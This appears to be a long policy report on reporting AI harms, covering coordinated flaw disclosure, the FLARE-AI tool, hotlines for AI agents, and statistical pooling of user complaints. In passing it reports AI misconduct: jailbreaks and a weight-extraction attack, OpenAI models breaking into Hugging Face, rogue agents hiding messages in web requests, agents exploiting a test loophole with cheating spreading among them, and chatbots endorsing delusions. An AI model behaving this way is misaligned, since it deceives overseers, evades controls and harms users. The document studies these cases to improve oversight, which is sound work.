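State enforcement is also partly protected from politics. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, so the suits don't follow the usual party lines over regulating business. No one official can call off all the suits, either. The states' earlier campaign against Meta suggests what persistence can achieve. Forty-two attorneys general sued that company in 2023, and *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that it has since agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

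Consumer protection agencies have real power, but the connection between a complaint and a decision to use that power is weak. The FTC could improve it cheaply by giving AI harm its own category and letting people attach a conversation. A Utah investigator searching Sentinel for chatbots that discourage people from taking their medication would then have some chance of finding all the cases, rather than only those that happened to use the right words.

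## The case for a shared system for disclosing AI flaws

When someone complains to the FTC about ChatGPT, the makers of competing chatbots don't hear about it, even if their products have the same fault. Claude, for example, has endorsed users' stories of persecution, much as ChatGPT allegedly did in the Utah case. Supporters of shared disclosure want one report to reach every company whose product might be affected, modeled on how software companies handle security holes.

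### What software security already has

In software, *coordinated disclosure* begins when a researcher finds a security flaw in a program and privately tells the company that makes it. The two agree on a publication date, and the company tries to fix the flaw before then. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all. The flaw may also get a public number under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) scheme, which helps customers check whether they are still exposed.

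The practice of disclosing software vulnerabilities took about three decades to develop. US civilian agencies must now have a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt one. Longpre and colleagues cite research from 2010 that found companies fix flaws much faster when the flaws are disclosed. Many companies also pay for reports through *bug bounties*.

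In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argued that AI lags far behind software security in how flaws are reported. The paper has 34 authors from machine learning, security, law, social science and policy. In a talk of the same name, Longpre (2025) said that some people who find a flaw in an AI system tell nobody because they don't know where to report it. Others email a single company, or post the flaw on social media so that nobody else gets the credit. Longpre said that Google alone paid researchers $12 million in 2024 for finding faults in its software, but that there was little comparable money for finding other kinds of AI flaw.

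The case for sharing reports depends on how often different companies' models have the same flaws. The clearest example is a *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request so that a model breaks its own rules. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only OpenAI may leave Google's and Anthropic's products open to the same trick. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls such flaws "transferable".

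Many faults don't carry over from one company's AI to another's. The flattering GPT-4o update and the Claude Code bug each came from one company's changes, so competitors could have done little with a report of either. They could do more with evidence of a tendency that several companies' training methods might produce, such as agreeing with users' delusions.

AI flaws are also harder to demonstrate than security holes. A chatbot may give a dangerous answer once and a sensible one the next ten times. Once a company changes its model, nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, had already proposed adapting the software practice to flaws unrelated to security.

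Hundreds of people tried a process for reporting AI flaws at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference. The organizers gave them a document describing what a model was meant to do. Participants had to show statistically that the model behaved differently, and an independent panel settled disputes. The exercise showed that the process can work when participants are skilled and someone is responsible for resolving disputes.

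### The three proposals

The 2025 paper first proposes a standard flaw report. It would identify the system, give the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name any policy the flaw violates. If the flaw is a bad answer, the report should also estimate how often that answer appears. Researchers would follow rules of engagement, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) summarizes as doing no harm to users, protecting privacy and reporting responsibly.

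Longpre and Appel next propose that developers run disclosure programs that accept all kinds of flaws. Existing bounties often cover only security, so they exclude problems such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm. They also want a reporting page where people can stay anonymous and follow the repair, because many companies offer only an email address.

These programs would include a *safe harbor*, a company's promise not to sue researchers or ban their accounts if they follow the program's rules. Terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". A psychologist who wrote a script to pose as a suicidal user in a thousand chatbot conversations might break such terms and lose her account halfway through. Safe harbor would not have helped the Utah mother, who wasn't testing anything, but it could protect a researcher who tried to find out whether ChatGPT gives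 other people the same advice about their medication.

Malicious hackers might claim to be researchers, so the proposal withdraws protection from anyone who breaks the rules of engagement. A company can also promise only what it will do itself. Cohen and Sherrets report in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that HackerOne has also supported a copyright exemption for good-faith AI research and asked the US Justice Department to extend its protections for security researchers. Bugcrowd warns that research could be stifled without safe harbor. Both companies run disclosure programs for other companies, staff from both helped write the 2025 paper, and both would gain customers if developers followed its advice. Still, safe harbor has long been normal in software security, and companies there have continued to offer it.

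The last and most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and send them to everyone who could help, including data suppliers, model developers, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of a flaw after a delay, and the center would decide how long to wait for sensitive flaws. If a small company had built the chatbot in the Irish example on someone else's model, the center could pass the sister's report to the model's developer. No such center appears to exist yet.

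### What the survey of reporting systems found

The research group then started building the form. In the FLARE-AI study, Longpre and colleagues compared twelve existing systems. Four belong to AI developers (two to OpenAI, one each to Anthropic and Google), and security organizations and public databases run most of the rest. Between June and August 2025 the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. They found five recurring problems:

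1. Reporting routes are hard to find, and their rules are unclear. Only three of the twelve systems accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT's and the AI Incident Database's. Nine have some route to publication, and eight coordinate with other organizations.
2. People can't easily tell which flaws a system accepts. Google's reward program defines four categories of attack using prompts but accepts only three of them. The public databases also classify harms differently.
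3. The forms ask for very different amounts of information, from 7 fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on MITRE's. Most still miss details that developers need, such as the exact version of the model and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product.
4. Organizations seldom share reports, and those that do have no common format that computers can read. Only CERT and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, which affects how urgently a company must fix it.
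5. Few systems explain what to do about child sexual abuse material. Possessing it can be a crime even when someone keeps it as evidence. The AI Incident Database is the only one of the twelve that the study credits with guidance on its form, although Google directs people to a separate page for illegal content.

At most eleven of the twelve options in the comparison were open to the public. The comparison includes an OECD reporting framework that some governments, such as the Netherlands, use internally but that has no public form.

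### Filing a report

FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is the group's free, open-source answer to these problems. It begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves real or synthetic child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow, so a person who sees no possible malicious use skips the questions about attackers.

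If the Utah mother had used FLARE-AI, she would probably have answered yes, no and no, and it would have treated her report as a real-world incident. The six required fields cover the person reporting, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. She could have left out her contact details, selected ChatGPT as the system and marked the model version as unknown.

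She could choose psychological harm under "impact," then rate its severity separately for her son and for society. The researchers added this distinction after experts pointed out that sycophancy can look minor in one conversation but still be serious across millions.

FLARE-AI's full form has up to 30 fields. The mother could upload the transcript with a note explaining it, which the FTC's form doesn't allow. She could also give a session identifier, which would help OpenAI find the conversation in its logs. FLARE-AI would show her the OpenAI policies that the chatbot's answers might have broken.

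At the end, FLARE-AI produces a JSON-LD file, which labels each piece of information so that another organization's software can sort it. The mother could just download the file, or she could also send it to developers, security coordinators and incident databases from a list with the most likely recipients already selected by FLARE-AI.

FLARE-AI stores nothing by default. This leaves control with the person reporting and avoids a central collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal. But it also means FLARE-AI isn't an outside channel on its own. If the mother sent her report only to OpenAI, no outside body would have a copy.

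Unlike hers, the sample report in the FLARE-AI study describes a technical attack that extracts part of the weights of OpenAI's models through the company's API. It refers to the mathematics and code needed to repeat the attack and includes a plan to publish within 30 days. The sample answers yes to the question about harm, although it records that someone found the flaw by testing. If experts can't answer that question clearly, a frightened relative may also struggle with it.

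If a person answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, FLARE-AI's published design blocks the report and shows which authorities to contact. This keeps illegal images out of the system, but FLARE-AI then can't warn other developers that their image generators may have the same weakness. Child safety experts had suggested sending the evidence to an organization such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and filing a separate report, without the images, through FLARE-AI.

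### Who receives the reports

A report is only as useful as its recipients, and several of the best-known ones were built to collect news stories.

| Recipient | What it collects | First-hand accounts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms, including deliberate misuse | Has a form, but mainly collects cases from the news |
| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms | Has a form, but mainly catalogs published cases |
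| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Incidents and hazards around the world | No, it works from news articles |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Failures of security, ethics and performance | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Security flaws, including those in AI | Yes, mostly from researchers and companies |

The Berkman Klein Center (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database covers both mistakes by AI systems and malicious use of them. That breadth is useful, but because the database relies on the press, it favors cases that journalists find interesting and can document. The Utah mother's complaint, for example, would have been much easier to add after Gizmodo published it than on the day she made it.

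The OECD's monitor goes further and uses AI to summarize and classify articles. One entry, *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents* (2026), covers research showing that most widely used agents lack formal risk assessments. The monitor included the story because harm was plausible, although nobody had reported any direct harm. This is a sensible way to record hazards, but it means the number of entries doesn't show how many people were injured.

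According to PhoneArena, a newer British observatory collects incidents that users post on X instead of asking them to fill in a form. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, runs it under the UK's AI Security Institute. The observatory had counted more than 1,600 cases in 2026, over 300 of them in the latest month. The cases include AI agents hacking and impersonating people. This method picks up reports from people who would never look for an official form, but it misses anyone who keeps a family crisis off social media.

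Of the five recipients in the table, CERT has the most developed process for getting a flaw repaired. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT's experts will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. This process suits a flaw that exposes someone's email to a stranger. It is much less clear how CERT would handle a chatbot that persuades someone to stop taking their medication, since the CVE scheme has few precedents for harmful advice.

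### Hotlines for AI agents

Two hotlines that opened in September 2026 accept reports from AI systems themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggested in January 2025 that both humans and agents should be able to report incidents. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) connects the hotlines to a series of incidents in which agents misbehaved.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, created the AI Contact Hotline. He was one of three people who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Begeek's *Des hotlines pour que les IA puissent dénoncer d’autres IA* (2026) explains how his service works. Developers often limit an agent's internet access to fetching web pages. The agent can still write a warning into the address of the page it requests, and the hotline receives it with the request. Rogue agents had earlier used a similar trick to leave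 messages on a German wiki.

The other service, agenthotline.ai, is for agents with full internet access, which can send a report with one line of code. It also takes reports from humans and can publish them. Begeek's article does not name the service's operator or explain who reads the reports sent to either hotline, or whether anyone passes them to the developer. The only use of a report that the article describes is publication.

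Evidence on whether agents would use a hotline is mixed. In a Google DeepMind experiment that Begeek describes, 100 agents were working on mathematics problems when one found a loophole in the test. Cheating spread, and the agents "solved" 34 very hard problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents objected. They checked the false proofs, warned others and organized a boycott, and some alerted humans through a bug-reporting tool. In the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, only five or six agents out of thousands considered raising the alarm, and none did. A hotline might have made reporting easier, but the investigators' findings don't suggest that the lack of one was the main obstacle.

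Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, objects to the idea because he fears that training agents to watch one another will teach them the habits of an automated surveillance state. He would rather give them examples of friendly cooperation. An agent's accusation, like a chatbot's confession, also proves little without logs to support it. At best, the hotlines could alert humans to a rogue agent they had missed. No other agent was present to report the chatbot that the Utah son was talking to.

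### Whether ordinary users can use it

FLARE-AI's creators intend it for people like his mother. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes it as a system that lets "anyone" report a flaw. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) lists a chatbot that triggers delusional thinking among the cases it could handle.

However, the people who shaped it were mostly specialists. The 49 experts included 14 academics, 9 employees of AI developers and 6 people from incident databases. No mental health organization or group of ordinary users took part. The only trial sessions that Longpre and colleagues describe were with security researchers, who filed flaws they had already found. Security researchers know what a model version is and have usually saved their evidence.

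Some of the academics asked whether the form was for everyday users or for experts. In response, the researchers designed it for both. They put plain language first, added definitions that appear when the reader points at a term, and included "unknown" as an answer. These changes probably help, and six required fields are far less daunting than the 18 to 20 used by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Nobody has shown that a distressed relative can complete the form, or would think to look for it.

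Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence PBC, told Knight that such systems can receive a flood of reports, many of them trivial, and that they need the backing of credible organizations. Security researchers had also warned during the consultation that small variations of one prompt can produce many near-identical reports, and they suggested software that recognizes reports with the same meaning. FLARE-AI's sorting questions would help recipients handle a large volume, but someone at each organization would still have to read the reports.

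FLARE-AI also doesn't prepare reports for regulators. Longpre and colleagues call it a tool for coordination, not legal compliance, so the Irish man's sister couldn't use it to file a complaint under Article 85 of the EU AI Act. They say that others can extend the open format and that some recipients can already forward reports to authorities. A copy sent to the company might still serve as dated evidence of what the sister told it in a dispute over when the reporting deadline began.

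The case for a shared system most lacks evidence of results. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether FLARE-AI increases reporting, speeds up triage or improves coordination. Software security's record is encouraging but only partly comparable. A software company that ignores a security hole knows the researcher may publish it and criminals may then attack its customers. An AI developer that ignores one mother's account of her son faces much less pressure, especially if she doesn't want to make it public.

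### Adoption since June 2026

Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI as a demonstration on July 1, 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on its design. It could produce a complete report and list suitable recipients, but it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. CERT has since connected its vulnerability-handling system to FLARE-AI. There appears to be no public count of reports received or flaws repaired.

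Companies are also developing their own scheme for AI agents. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, support the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange. Participants would have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records of them, which FLARE-AI cannot require. But the draft covers cyber incidents involving agents, so it would do little to help someone harmed in conversation with a chatbot.

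Congress could provide the backing that Chowdhury wants. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which three House members from both parties introduced on June 18, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a voluntary reporting program. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses almost the same definition of a flaw as the group does, and specifies that a flaw need not involve harm or malicious intent. It would also create a national database, which a university or research institution could run.

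Ghosh and his colleagues told Knight that such a database would encourage developers to fix problems and let users compare products. The office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, the bill's lead sponsor, presents it mainly as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. The amended text allows for reports from others but doesn't guarantee the public a way to submit them or require developers to fix anything. The bill does not appear to have become law. If enacted, it would give NIST three years to report to Congress on how the program was working.

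## The case for pooling users' reports to find patterns

FLARE-AI can deliver one report to many organizations, but it doesn't combine reports. If 300 families used it to send OpenAI accounts like the Utah mother's, OpenAI would have 300 separate files, and somebody would still have to notice that they were alike.

Dai and colleagues propose what they call *aggregated individual reporting*, in which people who have had a bad experience with an AI system report it to one body. That body analyzes the reports together as they arrive and acts when it finds a problem.

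Dai and colleagues argue that developers can test only for failures somebody has thought of, while hundreds of millions of people use chatbots in ways no tester imagined. One bad experience is weak evidence, and the user often can't tell whether it points to a real fault. In a study that Dai and colleagues cite, people looking for harmful behavior in algorithms were unsure whether what they had found was harmful when they didn't know what had happened to others. Many similar accounts are much harder to explain by chance.

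Reddit posts provide some evidence that this could work for chatbots. Dai and other researchers analyzed a ChatGPT forum and found that descriptions of using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to increase substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone reading the forum systematically could have spotted the change almost as it happened, nearly a year before the flattering update. The posts can't show how common such use was, or that GPT-4o caused the increase.

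Dai and colleagues also make a political argument. Researchers have tried consulting the public, before an AI model is released, about how it should behave, which is a little like holding an election. But between elections, citizens of a democracy can also object to what their government does, and chatbot users have no organized way to raise similar objections.

### What counts as pooled reporting

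Aggregated individual reporting has three defining parts:

1. **Individual reports.** People affected by one particular system describe specific experiences with it. They can include users' relatives, so the Utah mother would qualify.
2. **Analysis over time.** Whoever runs the scheme combines the reports to work out how the system behaves.
3. **Action that depends on the result.** Some findings lead the organizer to do something, such as withdraw an update, warn the public or gather evidence for a lawsuit.

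The news-based incident databases described earlier lack most of this. One entry, for example, describes New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, but not an occasion when the software failed. Counting such entries shows roughly how often the press covers each type of event, but very little about how any one product behaves.

Bug bounties collect reports about particular systems, but companies typically resolve each report separately. A company can pay for 50 reports and fix 50 bugs without checking whether they share a cause. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that has all three parts.

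### Vaccine reports

Their main example of a working scheme is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs with the Food and Drug Administration. Patients can report health problems after a vaccination, and manufacturers and health professionals must report some of them. Analysts look for problems that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. A suspicious pattern can lead to more research or a public warning.

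The COVID-19 vaccines show what pooling reports can add. In early 2021, doctors began describing patients who had developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination. *Disentangling a Thorny Issue* reports that Israel's health ministry recorded 136 definite or probable cases between December 2020 and May 2021, and that European regulators began a review in April. The problem was easy to miss in the American data, where only 103 of the 127,496 VAERS reports from roughly the same months were labeled myocarditis, according to *Myocarditis and Other Cardiovascular Complications of the mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccines*.

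*Myocarditis after COVID‐19 mRNA vaccination* notes that by June 2021 VAERS had 1,226 reports of myocarditis after 296 million doses of the mRNA vaccines, or about four per million. Researchers who analyzed the reports by age and sex found that the increased risk was concentrated in young men. The overall average hid this pattern, and a doctor with one or two patients could not have established it.

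In this case doctors raised the alarm, and the pooled reports then helped show who was at risk. Dai and colleagues say VAERS has been the first to reveal many other side effects. But it can't measure how often a side effect happens, because many cases go unreported and a report isn't a confirmed diagnosis.

### Complaints about banks

By contrast, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates US banks and lenders, forwards complaints to the companies concerned, which are supposed to answer the customers. It then normally publishes the complaints in a database, without personal details. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 6.6 million complaints in 2025, of which the bureau forwarded 90%. Companies answered 99.6% of these on time. They closed 53% with an explanation and 37% with a remedy other than money, such as correcting a credit report.

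This serves the person complaining better than the FTC does. If such a bureau had existed for chatbots, the Utah mother would probably have had a reply from OpenAI within weeks. Dai and colleagues object that the arrangement is designed to settle individual complaints, not to find problems common to many of them. They write that, to their knowledge, insights from the database have not led to enforcement or legislation.

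This is probably too strong as a statement about enforcement. The CFPB's *Life cycle of an enforcement action* lists consumer complaints first among the sources its staff use to decide what to investigate. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that many of the bureau's cases begin with a complaint. According to PerformLine, a compliance vendor, former CFPB associate director Chris D'Angelo has said that complaints "factored heavily into the enforcement actions that we brought".

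A narrower version of the claim may still be right, since none of these sources names a case that began with somebody noticing a trend across the database. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) credits the database with helping the bureau identify patterns of deception, but the case it describes, a $1.7 billion fine for the bank Wells Fargo, began with a whistleblower. The data could certainly support such work. Littwin (2016) points out that complaints can inform both rules and enforcement, although the people who complain aren't a random sample, and several academic studies have found worrying trends by analyzing many complaints together.

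The bureau's current leadership has shown little interest in enforcement of any kind. According to Americans for Financial Reform (2026), an advocacy coalition, the leadership has opened one new case and dropped or ended 47.

### Pooling without official power

Outsiders can also pool users' experiences. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran RegretsReporter, a project in which volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. The combined data showed that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. An individual viewer might have suspected the recommendations but could hardly have discovered the difference between languages.

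YouTube responded publicly to the findings but never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of them. FairFare, a similar project that pools data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, had clearer results. Dai and colleagues credit its statistics with helping drivers organize and directly affecting legislation.

Both projects measured something their organizers had chosen in advance, which is easier than searching for an unknown fault. They also needed money. Mozilla paid for RegretsReporter, but Dai and colleagues warn that many outside auditors cease to exist. The browser extension UberCheats, for example, attracted praise but is no longer available.

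### Comparing who reports with who uses the product

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for one kind of pattern, a system that harms some groups of people more often than others. For each group, the test compares its share of the reports, *s*, with its share of the users, *u*. If every group suffered harm equally often and reported it equally readily, the two shares would match. The test flags a group when it has enough evidence that

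*s* / *u* > *β*

where *β* is a threshold above 1 that the organizer chooses.

A group can exceed the threshold because it suffers more harm or because its members complain more. To separate the two, the researchers use the *report-to-incidence ratio*, which is the number of reports divided by the number of people actually harmed. If a chatbot harms 500 people and 50 reports arrive, the ratio is 0.1. Mistaken reports count too, so a group that often complains without cause will have a high ratio. The quantities are related as follows:

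*s* / *u* = (group's risk ÷ average risk) × (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ average report-to-incidence ratio)

Nobody can work out the last factor from the reports alone. But if the organizer can safely assume it is at most some number *b*, a group that passes the test has a risk at least *β* / *b* times the average.

Suppose minors are 10% of a chatbot's users but account for 17.5% of the reports that it gave dangerous advice, so *s* / *u* is 1.75. If minors and their parents over-report by at most a factor of 1.25 compared with the average, minors' risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If they might over-report by a factor of 1.75, the same figures give no reason to think minors' risk is above average.

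This comparison would miss a fault that affects everyone equally. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users could have produced many more complaints without changing any group's share of them. An analyst would have to watch the total number of reports, as VAERS analysts do, to detect that increase.

### Testing as reports arrive

The example treats the shares as exact, but early on they can be misleading. If 7 of the first 40 reports come from minors, that 17.5% share could easily be due to luck. An ordinary significance test has a fixed chance of a false alarm, say 10%, but only for a single look at the data. An analyst who repeats the test after every report adds another chance of a false alarm each time, and will eventually get one. Looking only once, at the end of the year, would solve this problem but leave users exposed for months.

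*Sequential tests* limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the database, however often the analyst checks it. In the test that Dai and colleagues found most practical, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, report by report, that a group is overrepresented. If the group isn't overrepresented, the gambler has at most a one in ten chance of ever turning the $1 into $10, so large winnings are evidence that it is.

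Testing more groups raises the chance of a false alarm, so the researchers divide the permitted 10% chance equally among the groups. With 29 groups, the gambler must turn $1 into $290 before the test flags a group.

This protects only against chance. The test can show that a group is overrepresented among the reports, but not that the reports are true. Its basic form also assumes that the reports are independent, which is doubtful for a product that people constantly discuss online.

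### Two experiments

The researchers first replayed VAERS reports of myocarditis in the order in which they had arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and estimated each group's share of vaccinations from government data. The betting test found young men first at every threshold:

| Threshold (*β*) | Men aged 18–29 flagged | Boys aged 12–17 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | After 61 reports, March 23, 2021 | After 241 reports, May 8 |
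| 2.5 | After 69 reports, March 28 | After 259 reports, May 11 |
| 3.0 | After 80 reports, April 5 | After 302 reports, May 15 |

The boys came later partly because regulators didn't authorize the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. According to *An Overview of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era*, the CDC added myocarditis to its assessment of the vaccines' benefits and risks on June 23. The test would have flagged young men up to three months earlier.

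That comparison makes the test look somewhat better than it was. The researchers already knew that myocarditis was the problem, while an analyst in March 2021 would have had to pick it out from every other reported symptom. The researchers reply that doctors' early case reports could have provided the hint. The June date also marks a formal step, and European officials had been looking at the problem since April.

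The second experiment tried the method on less reliable reports. Journalists had found racial disparities in US mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants whose debts were low for their income. Using data on about 183,000 applicants to three large lenders, the researchers counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt. They then simulated three patterns of complaint and ran each 100 times on 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. These are the averages for the betting test:

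| Who complains | Reports before first alarm, *β* = 1.2 | Flagged group's true risk | Reports before first alarm, *β* = 1.8 | Flagged group's true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 times average | 16,425 | 1.98 times average |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

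Even when most complaints came from people with weak grounds for complaining, the first group flagged had, on average, suffered much more harm than usual. Bad reports caused the test to flag a group sooner, but the groups it flagged were, if anything, less severely affected. Raising the threshold from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed 11- to 26-fold, and in one of the 100 runs behind the highest figure, the test had found nothing after 40,000 reports.

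A faster, approximate version of the test was less dependable. With a threshold of 1.6 and mostly weak complaints, the first group it flagged had an average risk only 1.05 times the norm.

Pooled reports take longer to identify a small group that is being harmed than a large one, even when the harm is just as disproportionate. This is a drawback when the reports are about chatbots, because the people most at risk of delusions may be a tiny share of users.

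### Nobody outside knows who the users are

The test requires knowing each group's share of the users. Governments publish how many people in each age group have had a vaccine, but only a chatbot's developer has comparable records of its users, though people can lie about their age when they sign up. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislative commission JCOTS, treats this information gap between companies and the public as a policy problem in itself. It also finds that commercial chatbots lack independent incident reporting.

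Surveys can partly fill the gap. The commission cites Pew surveys in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots. But those figures cover all chatbots together, and a modest error in a group's estimated share of users can change the conclusion. If minors in the invented example were 14% of users instead of 10%, *s* / *u* would fall from 1.75 to 1.25, and over-reporting alone could explain the ratio. Some groups have no usable survey, so nobody knows, for example, what share of ChatGPT's users are in the middle of a delusional breakdown.

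Legislators could require developers to publish basic figures about their users. Until then, analysts could compare products with one another. *Myocarditis and pericarditis in individuals exposed to the Ad26.COV2.S, BNT162b2 mRNA* used VAERS data in this way to test whether people reported heart inflammation disproportionately after some COVID-19 vaccines. Analysts could similarly calculate what share of complaints about ChatGPT mention medication and compare it with the share for Claude or Gemini. They wouldn't need to know how many people use each chatbot, but they would miss a fault that all three have to the same degree.

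### Waves of news

Publicity can also change how many people report. Readers of Gizmodo's article about the FTC complaints may have learned for the first time that they could file one, so a jump in complaints the following week would not have shown that ChatGPT had become more dangerous. If the publicity had been about teenagers, it could also have increased minors' share of the reports. If parents became twice as likely as other people to report a given harm, we again could not conclude anything from the invented figure of 1.75.

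Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, measured how misleading news coverage can be. They studied self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision. The monthly totals of these official reports had almost no relationship to those in the AI Incident Database, with a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. Every month they compared had at least one official collision report, but the database recorded no cases in more than half of those months.

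Their answer borrows from the way health agencies handle patchy data in an epidemic. Analysts correct for late reports, divide by some measure of how much people use the technology, and adjust for media attention using Google searches. They then place each type of harm in one of six phases:

- no evidence that it has occurred
- rare
- expanding rapidly, without effective controls
- persistently common, without effective controls
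- still persistent, but controls are reducing it
- rare because controls are working

A phase is much less precise than a rate, but it may be enough to decide whether to keep watching or order an audit.

Statistics alone didn't identify the phases reliably. Classifications based on the news and on the official collision reports agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Abraham and colleagues therefore propose that expert panels interpret the data. The researchers read the news-based cases themselves and used their knowledge of the industry to identify three turning points in California: the arrival of Waymo's cars, the expansion of its competitor Cruise, and Cruise's withdrawal. This is encouraging, but they had already seen the official data, and an independent panel might do worse.

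The researchers also studied deepfakes. There are no official figures on deepfake use, so they used the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a rough measure. The adjusted data showed a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged. A panel studying chatbot delusions could similarly combine complaints, surveys of chatbot use and the volume of news coverage. It would have an advantage over a deepfake panel because a few identifiable companies control the main chatbots, whereas anonymous users around the world have copies of deepfake software.

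### Fake and repeated reports

Bulk filing can inflate the number of complaints a popular system receives, as the CFPB's recent experience shows. It received 352,400 complaints in 2019 and 6.6 million in 2025, 88% of them about credit reporting. The bureau puts much of the blame on credit repair businesses that file complaints in bulk to improve their customers' credit records. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud and another 302,200 as duplicates.

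People could do the same to a chatbot reporting system. A competitor might want to make a product look dangerous, and users angry about a withdrawn model might organize a campaign, as the near-identical GPT-4o complaints to the FTC suggest. Dai and colleagues compare the danger to review bombing, in which crowds flood a product with bad ratings. The sequential test offers no defense, because it counts a thousand copied complaints as a thousand independent ones. AI can also reword each copy to make it harder to recognize.

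Letting the accused company screen out fake complaints also carries risks. One credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of the complaints that companies returned to the CFPB as suspected fraud. The bureau may have been the main target of fake complaints, but complaints returned for this reason don't appear in the public database, so the company's decision also affects what outsiders can see.

Dai and colleagues suggest checking a subset of the reports. If staff contacted 200 people at random and asked each for the conversation, they could estimate how many of the rest were genuine. Stricter checks on everyone would stop more fakes but could also put off people with real complaints. In February 2026 the CFPB added a notice in capital letters telling people not to file until they had taken several other steps. According to WTOP, consumer groups think the notice will probably deter some people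 from continuing with a complaint.

### People who never report

Underreporting is harder to correct than overreporting, because the limit *b* guards only against groups that report too much. Suppose people prone to delusions suffer harm twice as often as the average user but are half as likely to report it. Their share of the reports then matches their share of the users, so the test will not flag them.

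This is likely to happen with chatbots, because a man who believes that ChatGPT has revealed his secret mission sees nothing to complain about. Claude users, as described earlier, gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. The best remedy is to accept reports from relatives and let them describe weeks of conversation instead of a single answer. Research on other public reporting systems suggests that statisticians can partly correct for groups that report less often. Neither approach helps much if a user lives alone and nobody notices the problem.

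Children also depend on others to speak for them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or endangered minors. Most came from the OECD's monitor, and the rest from the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database. The largest category was harm to a child's dignity or identity, with 475 cases. Psychological harm came second with 409, including 79 cases of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. Sexualization and sexual exploitation together accounted for 447 cases, a third of the total.

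One of these cases shows why a reporting button inside an app isn't enough. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app. A pooled system would have to accept reports from people like them, as well as from users.

Jiao and colleagues also classified the incidents by cause, attributing 196 mainly to technical failures of the model and 779 to the way people or organizations had designed, deployed or supervised the product. They treat this result as provisional because the two people who did the classifying often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.67, and researchers usually want more than 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions.

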